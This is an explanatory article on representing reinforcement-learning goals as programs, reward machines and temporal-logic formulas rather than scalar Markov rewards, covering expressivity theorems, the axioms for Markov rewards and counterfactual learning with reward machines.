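# Representing goals as programs and structured language instead of scalar rewards

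## Reward functions, and what it means to write a goal as a program

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Practitioners usually state the goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the system experiences. Some proposals from robotics, cognitive science and language model training instead state the goal as a symbolic structure with reusable parts. The structure may be a small automaton, a formula in a logic with operators for "always" and "until", a program that scores a recording of behaviour, or a list of written criteria. Most of these structures still produce a number, so the disagreement is mainly about the form of the goal and how much of the past it can take into account.

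### The standard formulation

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, calls the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each time step $t$, the agent observes the state $S_t$, a description of its situation, and selects an action $A_t$. One step later, it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and enters a new state $S_{t+1}$. States and actions can have internal structure, such as a list of sensor readings, but the reward is always a single number. The agent acts according to a policy, which gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

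The agent's objective is reward over the long run, which the chapter makes exact through the discounted return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives ten steps from now is multiplied by $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. When a task has a definite end, $\gamma$ can equal 1, and the return is the sum of the rewards. A good policy is one with a high expected return.

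In practice people choose the numbers by hand. A robot learning to walk might receive reward in proportion to its forward motion, and one that collects empty cans might receive +1 per can. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it could learn to capture pieces but lose the game.

Sutton's reward hypothesis generalizes from such cases to the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the field's dogmas, but concedes that the label is unfair because the hypothesis was originally meant to organize thinking about goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, without calling it true or false.

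A small game shows where this formulation runs into difficulty. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom. The most common components of those games combine into throwing a ball into a bin, and the researchers mention putting the bin on the bed as a way of preparing the room. With a simple scoring rule added, the player puts the bin on the bed, then throws balls into it and scores one point for each different ball that lands inside. A goal program for this game is an executable expression that takes a trace (the recorded sequence of states and actions) and returns the score.

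### Scalar, Markov, opaque

Critics of reward functions make three separate complaints, often together: the reward is a single number, it depends only on the latest step, and it has no parts that anyone can read or reuse. Writing the goal as a program gives it readable, reusable parts and usually lets the reward depend on earlier steps, but does little about the reward being a single number.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate the objection to scalar rewards with an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. It is hard to see how one number could represent all the trade-offs among them. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against four researchers, including Sutton, who had claimed that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and who preferred it to more specialized methods with several objectives.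 *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* adds the philosophical objection that encoding a goal as a reward function rules out the possibility that two outcomes are incomparable (neither is better, and they are not equally good) or incommensurable (they share no common scale).

A goal program that returns a single score has the same problem. A program for the taxi could have a separate clause for each concern, but its last line would still combine them, which means setting how much a minute's delay counts relative to a near miss. That weighting would at least be visible in the code. A programmer could return a list of numbers instead, but the benefit would then come from using a list, not from writing the goal as a program.

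The Markov complaint concerns memory. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step: the state, the action and the next state. Suppose a player throws the red ball into the empty bin, fetches it, returns to the same spot and throws it in again. The second throw can match the first in state, action and next state, so a Markov reward has to be the same for both. The game awards a point only for the first. (The order of events makes no trouble here. When a ball lands, the state already shows whether the bin is on the bed.)

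Giving up the Markov restriction does not mean giving up the single number, and Bowling and colleagues show exactly how the two come apart. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, or over lotteries between histories. They then assume the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice: the preferences cover every pair of options, contain no cycles, stay the same when someone mixes both options with the same third one, and allow a break-even lottery between a better and a worse outcome. Preferences of this kind always correspond to a utility function $u$ that gives each history a number. The reward for a new step $t$ after a history $h$ is then the change in utility:

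$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

In the ball game, $u(h)$ is the number of different balls that have landed in the bin since it went onto the bed. The reward is 1 when the red ball first lands and 0 when it lands again. Over a whole game the rewards add up to the final score, because the intermediate terms cancel. Every reward is a single number, but computing it may require remembering the whole history. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which not all goals satisfy.

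The usual fix is to enlarge the state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the Markov property as a requirement on the state, which has to include everything about the past that makes a difference for the future. If the state includes a list of the balls that have already scored, the reward in the ball game is Markov again. Goal programs work in much the same way. Davidson and colleagues wrote an interpreter that turns a program into a state machine, which tracks the player's progress through the trace. A programmer could add this memory by hand, but the interpreter derives its contents from the text of the goal, so nobody has to work them out again for each new game.

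The complaint that reward functions are opaque is more about practice than theory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that someone has to program a reward function, yet the agent normally receives it as a black box. It can query the reward for its current situation but has no access to the ideas the programmer used. The textbook formalism doesn't require this, since Sutton and Barto allow that an agent may know a good deal about how its rewards are computed and insist only that it cannot change that computation at will. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, object more broadly to turning every goal directly into a reward function, both when people specify goals to machines and when agents set goals for themselves.

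Writing a goal as a program makes its parts visible. *InterEvolve* (2026) describes a system that evolves reward programs for humanoid robots that walk and handle objects. Each program consists of adjustable constants and a series of stages, and each stage has its own reward code, a completion condition and optional local memory. The search can change one stage to reward horizontal instead of upward motion of the object, without changing the rest of the program. However, visible structure does not by itself add memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any Markov reward can be expressed as a one-state reward machine, a type of automaton they propose.

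### Every coded reward function is already a program

Engineers write reward functions in code, so the goals of reinforcement learning have been programs all along. Saying that goals should be programs therefore adds nothing until someone specifies the language.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives an extreme case in which the goal is to follow one policy $\pi^*$ that assigns a fixed action to each state. The reward hypothesis is then trivially true, because the reward can be +1 whenever the agent's action matches $\pi^*$ and −1 otherwise. That rule fits in one line of code, but only because $\pi^*$ contains all the detail. For the ball game, a table for $\pi^*$ would list the right movement for every position of the player and of every ball, and a reader could go through much of it without learning that the game was about getting balls into a bin. Bowling and colleagues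 have a related worry that if a goal is defined by behaviour, and so is already a policy, the only computation left for an intelligent agent is to carry the policy out.

So the proposal has content only relative to a goal language, which is a set of primitives and a grammar for combining them. For the ball game, the primitives would include predicates (true-or-false statements such as "the ball is in the bin"), a way to order events, and a way to count distinct objects. The game takes a few lines in such a language. Versions that use blocks, put the bin on the desk, or require the player to stand on the rug are just as brief, and each shares most of its text with the original. A language whose only primitives were pixel values and arithmetic might still be able to express the game, but few people would want to write it that way, and a program searching for new goals would be unlikely to find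 it.

A designer who has already seen a set of goals can write any of them as a short program by adding a primitive for it. Davidson and colleagues developed their language by going back and forth between the participants' games and the grammar, so its good fit to those games is weak evidence on its own. Goals that the designers had not seen are a harder test.

### The form of a goal and its meaning

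Two goal programs can look different and express the same goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, address this with a distinction from linguistics. The syntax of a goal is its form, meaning its symbols and the rules for combining them. Its semantics is what the form stands for, which in their account of reinforcement learning is a set of preferences over policies, or a ranking of ways to behave. Neither a single reward of 7 nor a total of 7 has meaning by itself. If the ball game gave ten points per ball instead of one, the scores would change but the ranking would stay the same. If the player decides when to stop, however, adding a point to every time step would change the ranking to favour a game that never ends.

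Reward shaping is a less obvious case of two forms with the same meaning. A designer shapes a reward by adding intermediate rewards that help a beginner learn. Suppose the ball game also gives 0.1 points for picking up a ball. With enough time, a player could beat any score earned by playing as intended by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same ball. The designer can prevent this by deducting 0.1 points whenever a ball leaves the player's hand. Over any game that begins and ends with empty hands, the additions and deductions cancel, so every policy keeps its original total and the ranking of policies stays the same.

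Andrew Ng and colleagues proved the general result in 1999. Let $\Phi$ be a function that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add

$$\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. In the discounted sum all these terms cancel except $-\Phi(S_0)$, for the starting state, provided the potential is zero when the game ends. That remainder is the same for every policy. The two reward functions can therefore differ at nearly every step and still mean the same goal.

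Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, reach a similar view from the study of cognition. They define a goal as a preference ordering over distributions of experience. The goal determines which differences between experiences matter. To someone who only wants to get to the park, all routes there are equivalent. If she also wants a coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café form a separate class.

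Whether two programs express the same goal can depend on whether a goal ranks policies or experiences. In a room where balls are the only loose objects, "one point for each different ball" and "one point for each different object" rank all policies alike, but they no longer do once a block is added. If the meaning of a goal is a ranking of policies, then two programs can mean the same thing in one environment and different things in another. Bowling and colleagues define preferences over histories of experience, without reference to the environment, so under their definition the two programs express different goals even in the room with only balls.

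Abel and Ho also give a reason to combine goals before planning, rather than combining the behaviours that planning produces. In one situation, a rat's goal is to reach a big cheese and a small blue one. In another, its goal is to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two best paths might send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. If the rat combines the goals before planning, it finds a path that collects all three.

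When two ways of writing a goal have the same or nearly the same meaning, the choice between them depends on what each makes easy. Abel and Ho compare eating out less with cooking at home more. The two goals are close in meaning, but it is easier to start planning from one dish to cook than from the many places to avoid. Markov rewards have long had this kind of advantage because they permit dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it. Abel and Ho attribute much of the history of rewards to such conveniences and little of it to expressivity. In their table of goal languages, reward programs can express more than Markov rewards, but the entry for what they make easy is just "Diverse". That is probably as much as anyone can say in general, since what is easy depends so much on the particular language. For example, when a program's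 score depends on the whole trace, dynamic programming can be used only after an interpreter has turned the program's memory into extra state.

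## Goals that a step-by-step reward cannot express

Markov rewards are convenient for planning and learning, but they cannot express some simple goals. Suppose a conveyor belt carries two cabinet doors past a robot, one after the other, and the robot fits a brass or steel handle to each. The goal is for the two handles to match, in either metal. By the time the second door arrives, the first is out of sight and the robot's state does not record which handle was fitted to it, so no Markov reward can express this goal.

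The proof takes a few lines. The robot passes through the same two states in the same order whatever it does. A policy therefore amounts to a choice of handle for each door, and its value is the sum of two terms:

$$V = f_1(\text{handle on door 1}) + f_2(\text{handle on door 2})$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the rewards for the two steps, with any discount included in $f_2$. A reward that expresses the goal has to give both matching policies a higher value than both mismatched ones. So brass on both doors must beat brass followed by steel. The term $f_1(\text{brass})$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

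$$f_2(\text{brass}) > f_2(\text{steel})$$

Steel on both doors must also beat steel followed by brass, which requires

$$f_2(\text{steel}) > f_2(\text{brass})$$

The right handle for the second door depends on the first, but a Markov reward for the second step has to be the same whatever happened before, so these two requirements contradict each other.

A designer could still get matching handles by giving one point for each brass handle, which makes brass on both doors, one of the acceptable policies, optimal. However, this reward ranks steel on both doors below the two mismatched policies, so a robot that runs short of brass would score higher by fitting one handle of each kind than by fitting two of steel.

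In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove the general result using the opposite case, where the agent has to take a different action in each state. They treat a task as a division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and consider only policies that assign a fixed action to each state. For some divisions in some finite environments, no Markov reward places every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. The same holds when the task is a partial ranking of policies, or of trajectories of a fixed length. For some tasks, no Markov reward works even if the designer can also choose the discount rate.

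Abel and Ho's informal restatement of the theorem is too strong because it implies that such a division exists in every finite environment. If there is only one state, a designer can give a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others.

Abel and colleagues tested how often the problem arises in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, which allow 81 policies. For each setting, they drew 200 random divisions of the policies into acceptable and unacceptable, and checked whether any Markov reward could express each division. In nearly all settings, some divisions could not be expressed, and such failures became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. A random division of 81 policies is not much like a goal that a person would have, so these results are weak evidence of how often designers run into the problem. A more natural example from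 their paper is the goal "always move in the same direction", which no Markov reward can express in a grid world whose state is the agent's position.

Their test for expressibility turns the task into a set of linear inequalities, then either returns a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the designer has to supply the environment's transition probabilities and a possibly very long list of acceptable policies.

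### One remembered bit

Adding one bit to the state removes the contradiction here too. The state "second door" becomes two states, "second door, brass on the first" and "second door, steel on the first". A reward of 1 for a matching handle and 0 for any other is now Markov, and it ranks the policies correctly. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and others published a simple procedure in 2022 that resolves the mirror-image case by constructing a new state in this way.

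This is a good reply in practice, but anyone who makes it concedes the theoretical point. The original state already contained everything needed to predict what happens to the doors on the conveyor belt, so the robot needs the extra bit only for the goal. If designers may add whatever a goal requires, they can eventually put the whole history into the state. Every reward is then Markov by definition, which makes the claim that Markov rewards are sufficient true but empty.

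How much the state has to store depends on the goal. Moving in a constant direction on a grid takes two bits to record one of four directions, while other goals need a running total. Adding memory also makes new policies possible. A robot with the extra bit can follow the policy "match whatever is on the first door", which was not among its original four policies.

### Five axioms for a Markov reward

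Bowling and colleagues give an exact condition for when a Markov reward is enough. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already guarantee a utility for every history. The fifth, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference, guarantees that the utility breaks up into Markov rewards. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ for each step $t$ such that

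$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history that starts with step $t$ and continues with $h$. The discount can differ from step to step, so the condition is looser than the textbook formulation with one constant rate.

To see what the fifth axiom demands, take two possible continuations, $A$ and $B$, and put the same step in front of both. The reward $r(t)$ cancels:

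$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Since $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1, the first step can shrink or remove the difference between the two continuations, but it can never reverse it. The cabinet-door example requires a reversal, because brass is the better continuation after a brass handle and the worse one after a steel handle.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
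|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options compare, even if only as equally good | Serve both justice and mercy, where neither outweighs the other and they are not equal |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third one leaves their order unchanged | Earn as much as possible while average energy use stays under a limit |
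| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Put safety first, and use earnings only to break ties |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | The same first step scales the difference between two continuations by $\gamma(t)$ | Fit matching handles |

Few people would defend a goal with cycles. Completeness is more doubtful, since it rules out incomparable outcomes.

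Preferences under a limit on average energy use can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi has to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A earns 100 and uses 10 units. Plan B earns 150 but uses 12, which exceeds the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin flip decides each day whether the taxi follows the chosen plan or plan C, which earns 50 and uses 4 units. Mixing A with C earns 75 on average and uses 7 units. Mixing B with C earns 100 and uses 8, which is within the limit, so the mixture with B is better. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar one for constrained problems and conclude that such problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. One could equally conclude that the axiom is too strict.

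Continuity fails when one concern has absolute priority. If no amount of earnings justifies any extra risk of a crash, then a lottery between a very profitable safe trip and a crash is worse than a modestly profitable safe trip, however small the chance of a crash, and becomes better only when that chance is zero. Many people say they put safety first in this sense, but anyone who drives across town for a cheaper meal accepts a small risk for a small gain.

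People's choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory in well-documented ways. Bowling and colleagues answer that how well people pursue their goals is separate from what those goals are.

The fifth axiom is much harder to defend as a requirement of rationality. It is not irrational to want matching handles, or to want a borrower to return a book only if she borrowed it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* uses an earlier condition called memorylessness, which requires that adding the same first step to two continuations leave their order unchanged. Bowling and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to their axiom if $\gamma(t)$ can also be greater than 1. Both versions describe a convenient class of goals, and a designer can reject them without being incoherent.

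### Fair shares, caution and keeping a way back

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies three families of tasks that designers might want. It requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, because learning in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, and a reward that is right only at the optimum may be misleading for all other policies.

Some of these goals combine several objectives. Suppose a robot hands out ten snacks to two children, Ann and Ben, and its goal is to make the smaller of their expected shares as large as possible. Always choosing Ann gives expected shares of 10 and 0, and always choosing Ben gives 0 and 10. Tossing a coin for each snack gives 5 and 5, which is the best of the three. But under a single reward, the value of tossing coins is the average of the values of the other two policies, so it cannot be higher than both.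 Skalse and Abate prove that a scalar Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several objectives only if the ranking follows some weighted sum of those objectives. Such a reward therefore cannot express fair shares, strict priorities or minimum thresholds, except in degenerate cases (for instance, when one child's share is never larger than the other's under any policy).

Caution is also hard to express as a step-by-step reward. A cautious agent may prefer a sure 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total. The sure option then scores about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. But one more point is then worth 1 to an agent that has nothing and only about 0.16 to an agent that has nine, so the reward for a step would have to depend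 on the running total. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root of another's. The same is true of any other increasing function, apart from rescaling and adding a constant.

The proof assumes a discount rate of at least 0.5, which covers nearly all rates used in practice, and it considers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. The transformation may still be possible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, for example, each state reveals the whole path that led to it, so a designer can attach any final score to the end of each branch. But the designer would need a detailed map of the environment, and the reward would be wrong anywhere else.

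Skalse and Abate call their last family modal tasks, because they concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to where it started. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner rolls down a step into the living room and stays there. In one house it could climb back up, but in another the step is too high. The robot's states and actions may be identical in both houses, yet it has followed the instruction in only one. A designer who knows the house can penalize every state from which the robot can't get back. But no single reward works in every house, unless the instruction makes no real difference. Abel and colleagues found that a task defined by a division of policies can similarly have a suitable reward in each of several environments but none that works in all of them.

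Tasks that a Markov reward cannot express may still be learnable. Researchers have built algorithms for strict priorities, constraints, some kinds of risk aversion, and some modal tasks such as avoiding side effects. These algorithms optimize something other than the expected sum of a single Markov reward.

### Whether a scalar reward is enough

The best-known argument about single-number rewards predates several of these results. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied with *Scalar reward is not enough*. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) summarizes their conclusion as being that scalar reward is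 insufficient for developing and aligning artificial general intelligence. Skalse and Abate describe the reply as a mixture of qualitative argument and biological evidence, which covers feasibility and safety as well as the range of goals a reward can express.

The theorems settle parts of this dispute. Silver and his co-authors were right about weighted combinations of objectives, but a Markov reward can represent no other combinations. Their claim about attitudes to risk is true if the reward can depend on the running total, but generally false if it cannot. The critics have the stronger case on fair expected shares and strict priorities, because the obstacle there is the single number itself.

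These limits on expressivity do little to refute the larger claim about intelligence. An agent might acquire perception, memory and planning by maximizing one simple reward in a rich environment, even though no such reward can express some other goals. A proof that a goal requires a reward made of several numbers also does not show that an intelligent system needs that goal. Expressivity matters most directly for alignment, because the designer starts with a particular goal and has to convey it to the system.

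### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compare the expressiveness of 17 formalisms for specifying goals, including Markov rewards. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

The practical candidates cannot be ordered from least to most expressive. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", ranks policies by the probability that they satisfy a formula. Consider an agent that can press a button or wait at each step, forever, under the formula "eventually press the button". Any policy that presses with a fixed positive probability at each step, whether 0.001 or 0.5, will eventually press the button with probability 1. LTL therefore ranks all such policies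 equally, and above never pressing. No discounted reward can give this ranking, because the discounted value must approach the value of never pressing as the probability of pressing approaches zero. The same limitation applies to reward machines, which are automata that add finite memory to a reward.

An LTL formula is either true or false, so when the environment and the policies are deterministic, every policy scores 0 or 1. LTL then cannot rank three policies in strict order, while ordinary rewards and reward machines can.

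Limit-average reward, the average reward per step over an infinite future, can also produce sudden jumps, but it is unaffected by anything that happens only at the beginning. A robot that assembles one cabinet correctly and then idles forever gets the same average as one that ruins the cabinet and then idles forever.

Two further formalisms modify the objective built on the sum of rewards. In regularised reinforcement learning, the objective also depends on the policy's action probabilities, so a designer can make unpredictability itself a goal. "Outer nonlinear" Markov rewards apply a function to the return after averaging it over all outcomes. They can express the goal that a parcel arrives with at least 95% probability, with no preference for a higher probability. Subramani and colleagues prove that each of five formalisms (these two, reward machines, LTL and limit-average reward) can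 express a ranking that none of the other four can.

Some formalisms include all five, but they look hard to use. One combines many reward functions and needs a separate one for each possible transition to reach its full power. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions would require 40,000 reward functions. The researchers suspect, but do not prove, that nobody can optimize the most expressive formalisms efficiently in general. They leave the trade-off between expressivity and tractability to future work.

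The comparison of formalisms is also limited to finite environments and stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend on the current state alone. All the proofs that one formalism cannot match another still hold for policies with memory, but some of the proofs that one can match another do not. For example, under stationary policies, a formalism that uses only the discounted frequency of each transition can reproduce every ranking of policies that a reward machine can. This fails once policies can depend on history, because a reward machine can then assign different totals to two policies with the same discounted frequencies. The comparison therefore probably understates the value of memory, which is the main advantage of goal programs.

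### How far a program gets

In Subramani and colleagues' comparison, a goal program whose expected score the agent maximizes corresponds to an arbitrary function from trajectories to numbers. In theory, such functions can express everything that reward machines, LTL and limit-average reward can, although no real program can finish reading an infinite trace.

A program removes only the last of the five axioms. It can express matching handles or the square root of a running total in one line of code each. But maximizing an expected score still means obeying the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a program cannot express the taxi's energy budget or the parcel's 95%. With Ann and Ben's snacks, a program can reward the robot for sharing evenly by scoring each trace by the smaller number of snacks that either child received, but it cannot express a preference for giving each child a fair chance.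 If one coin toss decides which child gets all ten, the expected score under any program is halfway between the scores for "all to Ann" and "all to Ben".

A program that receives only the trace cannot express modal tasks either, because the vacuum cleaner's trace can be the same in both houses. Skalse and Abate point out that LTL has the same limitation, since its formulas describe only what actually happens. Computation tree logic, a relative of LTL, can state that a return remains possible. A programmer could instead add a predicate for "can still get back", but another component would then need enough information about the house to determine when the predicate is true.

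The theorems are an argument against memoryless rewards, but they give no reason to prefer readable symbols to any other kind of memory. A neural network that reads the whole history and outputs a number avoids the constraint of the fifth axiom just as well as a program does, so writing the goal as a program needs a separate justification.

Abel and colleagues study Markov rewards because they doubt that rewards over arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning, since the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. If ten steps are possible at each moment, there are $10^{20}$ histories of twenty steps. The program for the cabinet doors reduces all of them to one bit, and anyone who reads the code can tell what that bit records. Not every program needs so little memory, since one that checks whether the agent has ever repeated itself may have to remember almost everything.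 But a goal language can make programs that need little memory the easy ones to write, and an agent with access to the program, not just its score, would know what to keep track of.

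## Reward machines and temporal logic

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A reward machine is a finite-state automaton that changes state in response to events in the environment and yields a reward at each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as keeping just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov.

### A machine for two balls

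The definition starts from a set $\mathcal{P}$ of predicates for the events that matter. The simplest kind of reward machine then has five parts:

- $U$, a finite set of states
- $u_0$, the state in which the machine starts
- $F$, a set of terminal states, which end the task
- $\delta_u: U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$, the transition function, which takes the current state and the set of predicates that are true at this step, and returns the next state
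- $\delta_r: U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$, the reward function, which takes the same two inputs and returns a number

A separate labelling function $L: S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$ maps each environment step to the set of predicates that hold. In the general version of the machine, $\delta_r$ assigns each machine state a Markov reward function instead of single numbers, so the reward can also depend on details like how much force a robot applies to its joints.

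Two predicates are enough for a ball game with one red ball and one blue ball. The predicate $r$ is true whenever the red ball lands in the bin while the bin is on the bed, and $b$ is the same for the blue ball. The machine has a state for each set of balls that have already scored: neither, red, blue and both. "Neither" is the initial state and "both" is terminal. A ball earns 1 point the first time it lands in the bin while the bin is on the bed, and 0 for later landings.

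| Step | What happens | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The red ball lands in the bin, which is on the floor | none | neither | 0 |
| 2 | The player empties the bin and puts it on the bed | none | neither | 0 |
| 3 | The red ball lands in the bin | $r$ | red | 1 |
| 4 | The player fetches the red ball | none | red | 0 |
| 5 | The red ball lands in the bin again | $r$ | red | 0 |
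| 6 | The blue ball lands in the bin | $b$ | both | 1 |

A Markov reward cannot distinguish the throws in steps 3 and 5, but the reward machine can because it is in a different state at each. Step 1 earns nothing because the labelling function checks where the bin is, so the machine never receives an $r$. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) calls the sequence of machine states a traversal. Each trace of labels has exactly one traversal, and each state in it shows how far the agent has got.

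### Learning from throws that earned nothing

To play well, the player has to take both the room and the machine into account, so the policy chooses actions for pairs $\langle s, u \rangle$ of an environment state and a machine state. With the state enlarged in this way, the reward is Markov over $S \times U$, and any standard learning algorithm works. Toro Icarte and colleagues take Q-learning as their baseline. It keeps an estimate $q(s, u, a)$ of the return from each action in each pair, and after every step moves that estimate towards

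$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s', u', a')$$

The drawback is that the player has to learn the same skill several times. Learning to throw the blue ball when neither ball has scored doesn't help once the red ball has scored, because the table has separate entries for the two situations.

Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this with counterfactual experience. After a real step from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm computes what the reward and the next machine state would have been for every machine state $\bar{u}$, and learns from all of these:

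$$\{\langle s, \bar{u}, a, \delta_r(\bar{u}, L(s,a,s')), s', \delta_u(\bar{u}, L(s,a,s')) \rangle \mid \bar{u} \in U\}$$

Suppose the red ball lands again at step 5 and earns nothing. The same throw would have earned a point if neither ball had scored, and would have earned a point and ended the game if only the blue ball had scored. The agent can learn from both of these invented experiences, which are as realistic as the real one because the ball's flight doesn't depend on the machine's state. Q-learning with a table of estimates still converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. To generate the invented experiences, the agent needs the machine itself, because a black box that returns only the current reward doesn't show what would have happened in other machine states.

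Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) point out a limit to this method in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*. In their delivery task, a box disappears from the grid once the agent collects it. If the agent later crosses the empty cell, the algorithm may compute what would have happened if the agent had not yet collected the box, and wrongly learn that entering the cell does not collect the box.

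Toro Icarte and colleagues report the gains as learning curves and don't give an overall speed-up factor. They ran 60 trials in a small simulated office, where the agent delivers coffee and mail and patrols four locations. With counterfactual experience, the agent quickly learned optimal behaviour on all four tasks, well ahead of the baseline. The gap was much larger in a Minecraft-like world with ten crafting tasks, where rewards are rarer.

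The clearest numbers come from a simulated cheetah-like robot that earns 1,000 points for each lap between two places. The robot completed about nine laps in 1,000 steps by the end of training with counterfactual experience. The same deep learning method without counterfactual experience was still no better than random behaviour after 30 million training steps, which took more than three days. This baseline also received the reward machine's state as input, so the difference comes from using the machine's transition and reward functions, not from having a memory.

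Counterfactual experience helps less when no machine state gives frequent rewards. In a second task, the robot earned its 1,000 points only at the end of a long run past four markers. With counterfactual experience, it only sometimes reached the end in about 120 steps. A hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine and rewards it for completing that transition, took fewer than 90 steps. But these policies aren't rewarded for what happens after their transitions, so in the lap task the robot ran at full speed towards each turning point and overshot, completing about six laps instead of nine.

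With these gains, the agent needs fewer steps in its environment, but computing time often goes up because the algorithm updates its estimates for every machine state after each step. For the ten crafting tasks learned together, the average run took 49.2 minutes instead of 1.3. The extra computation is worthwhile for a physical robot, because each step takes time and causes wear, but not for a fast simulation.

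### The same goal as a formula

LTL describes traces with formulas. It combines predicates with "and", "or" and "not", and adds four operators for time:

- $\bigcirc \varphi$ ("next"): $\varphi$ holds at the next step
- $\Box \varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ holds from now on
- $\Diamond \varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step
- $\varphi\, \mathcal{U}\, \psi$ ("until"): $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that

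The goal of getting both balls into the bin is

$$\Diamond r \wedge \Diamond b$$

This formula is true of the six-step trace above and false if the trace stops after step 5. It contains no points, so a game with one successful ball counts the same as a game with none. A rule that the player may not throw anything before the bin is on the bed would be written $\neg t\, \mathcal{U}\, o$, where $t$ means the player throws a ball and $o$ means the bin is on the bed.

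For finite traces, a formula can be turned into an automaton by working out what remains to be done after each step. Write $\varphi'$ for what remains of $\varphi$. A predicate becomes "true" if it is in the label and "false" if it isn't. The main operators follow three rules:

$$\Diamond \varphi \;\to\; \varphi' \vee \Diamond \varphi \qquad\quad \Box \varphi \;\to\; \varphi' \wedge \Box \varphi \qquad\quad \varphi\, \mathcal{U}\, \psi \;\to\; \psi' \vee (\varphi' \wedge \varphi\, \mathcal{U}\, \psi)$$

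After one step, "next $\varphi$" becomes $\varphi$, and another step must exist. When the trace ends, any remaining "always" counts as satisfied, and any remaining "eventually" or "until" counts as failed.

The rules simplify $\Diamond r \wedge \Diamond b$ as the balls land. If the red ball lands first, the first half becomes "true or $\Diamond r$", which is true, so only $\Diamond b$ is left. If the blue ball lands first, $\Diamond r$ is left. If nothing lands, the formula stays the same. Once both balls have landed, the formula is "true". The procedure therefore produces four formulas, which correspond exactly to the machine's four states. If the player throws too early, the rule about throwing reduces to "false", and nothing the player does later can make the trace satisfy the rule.

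The procedure always ends, because every remaining formula combines parts of the original one, and only finitely many combinations differ in meaning. With $m$ parts, there can be up to $2^{2^m}$ such combinations, so a short formula can produce a huge automaton.

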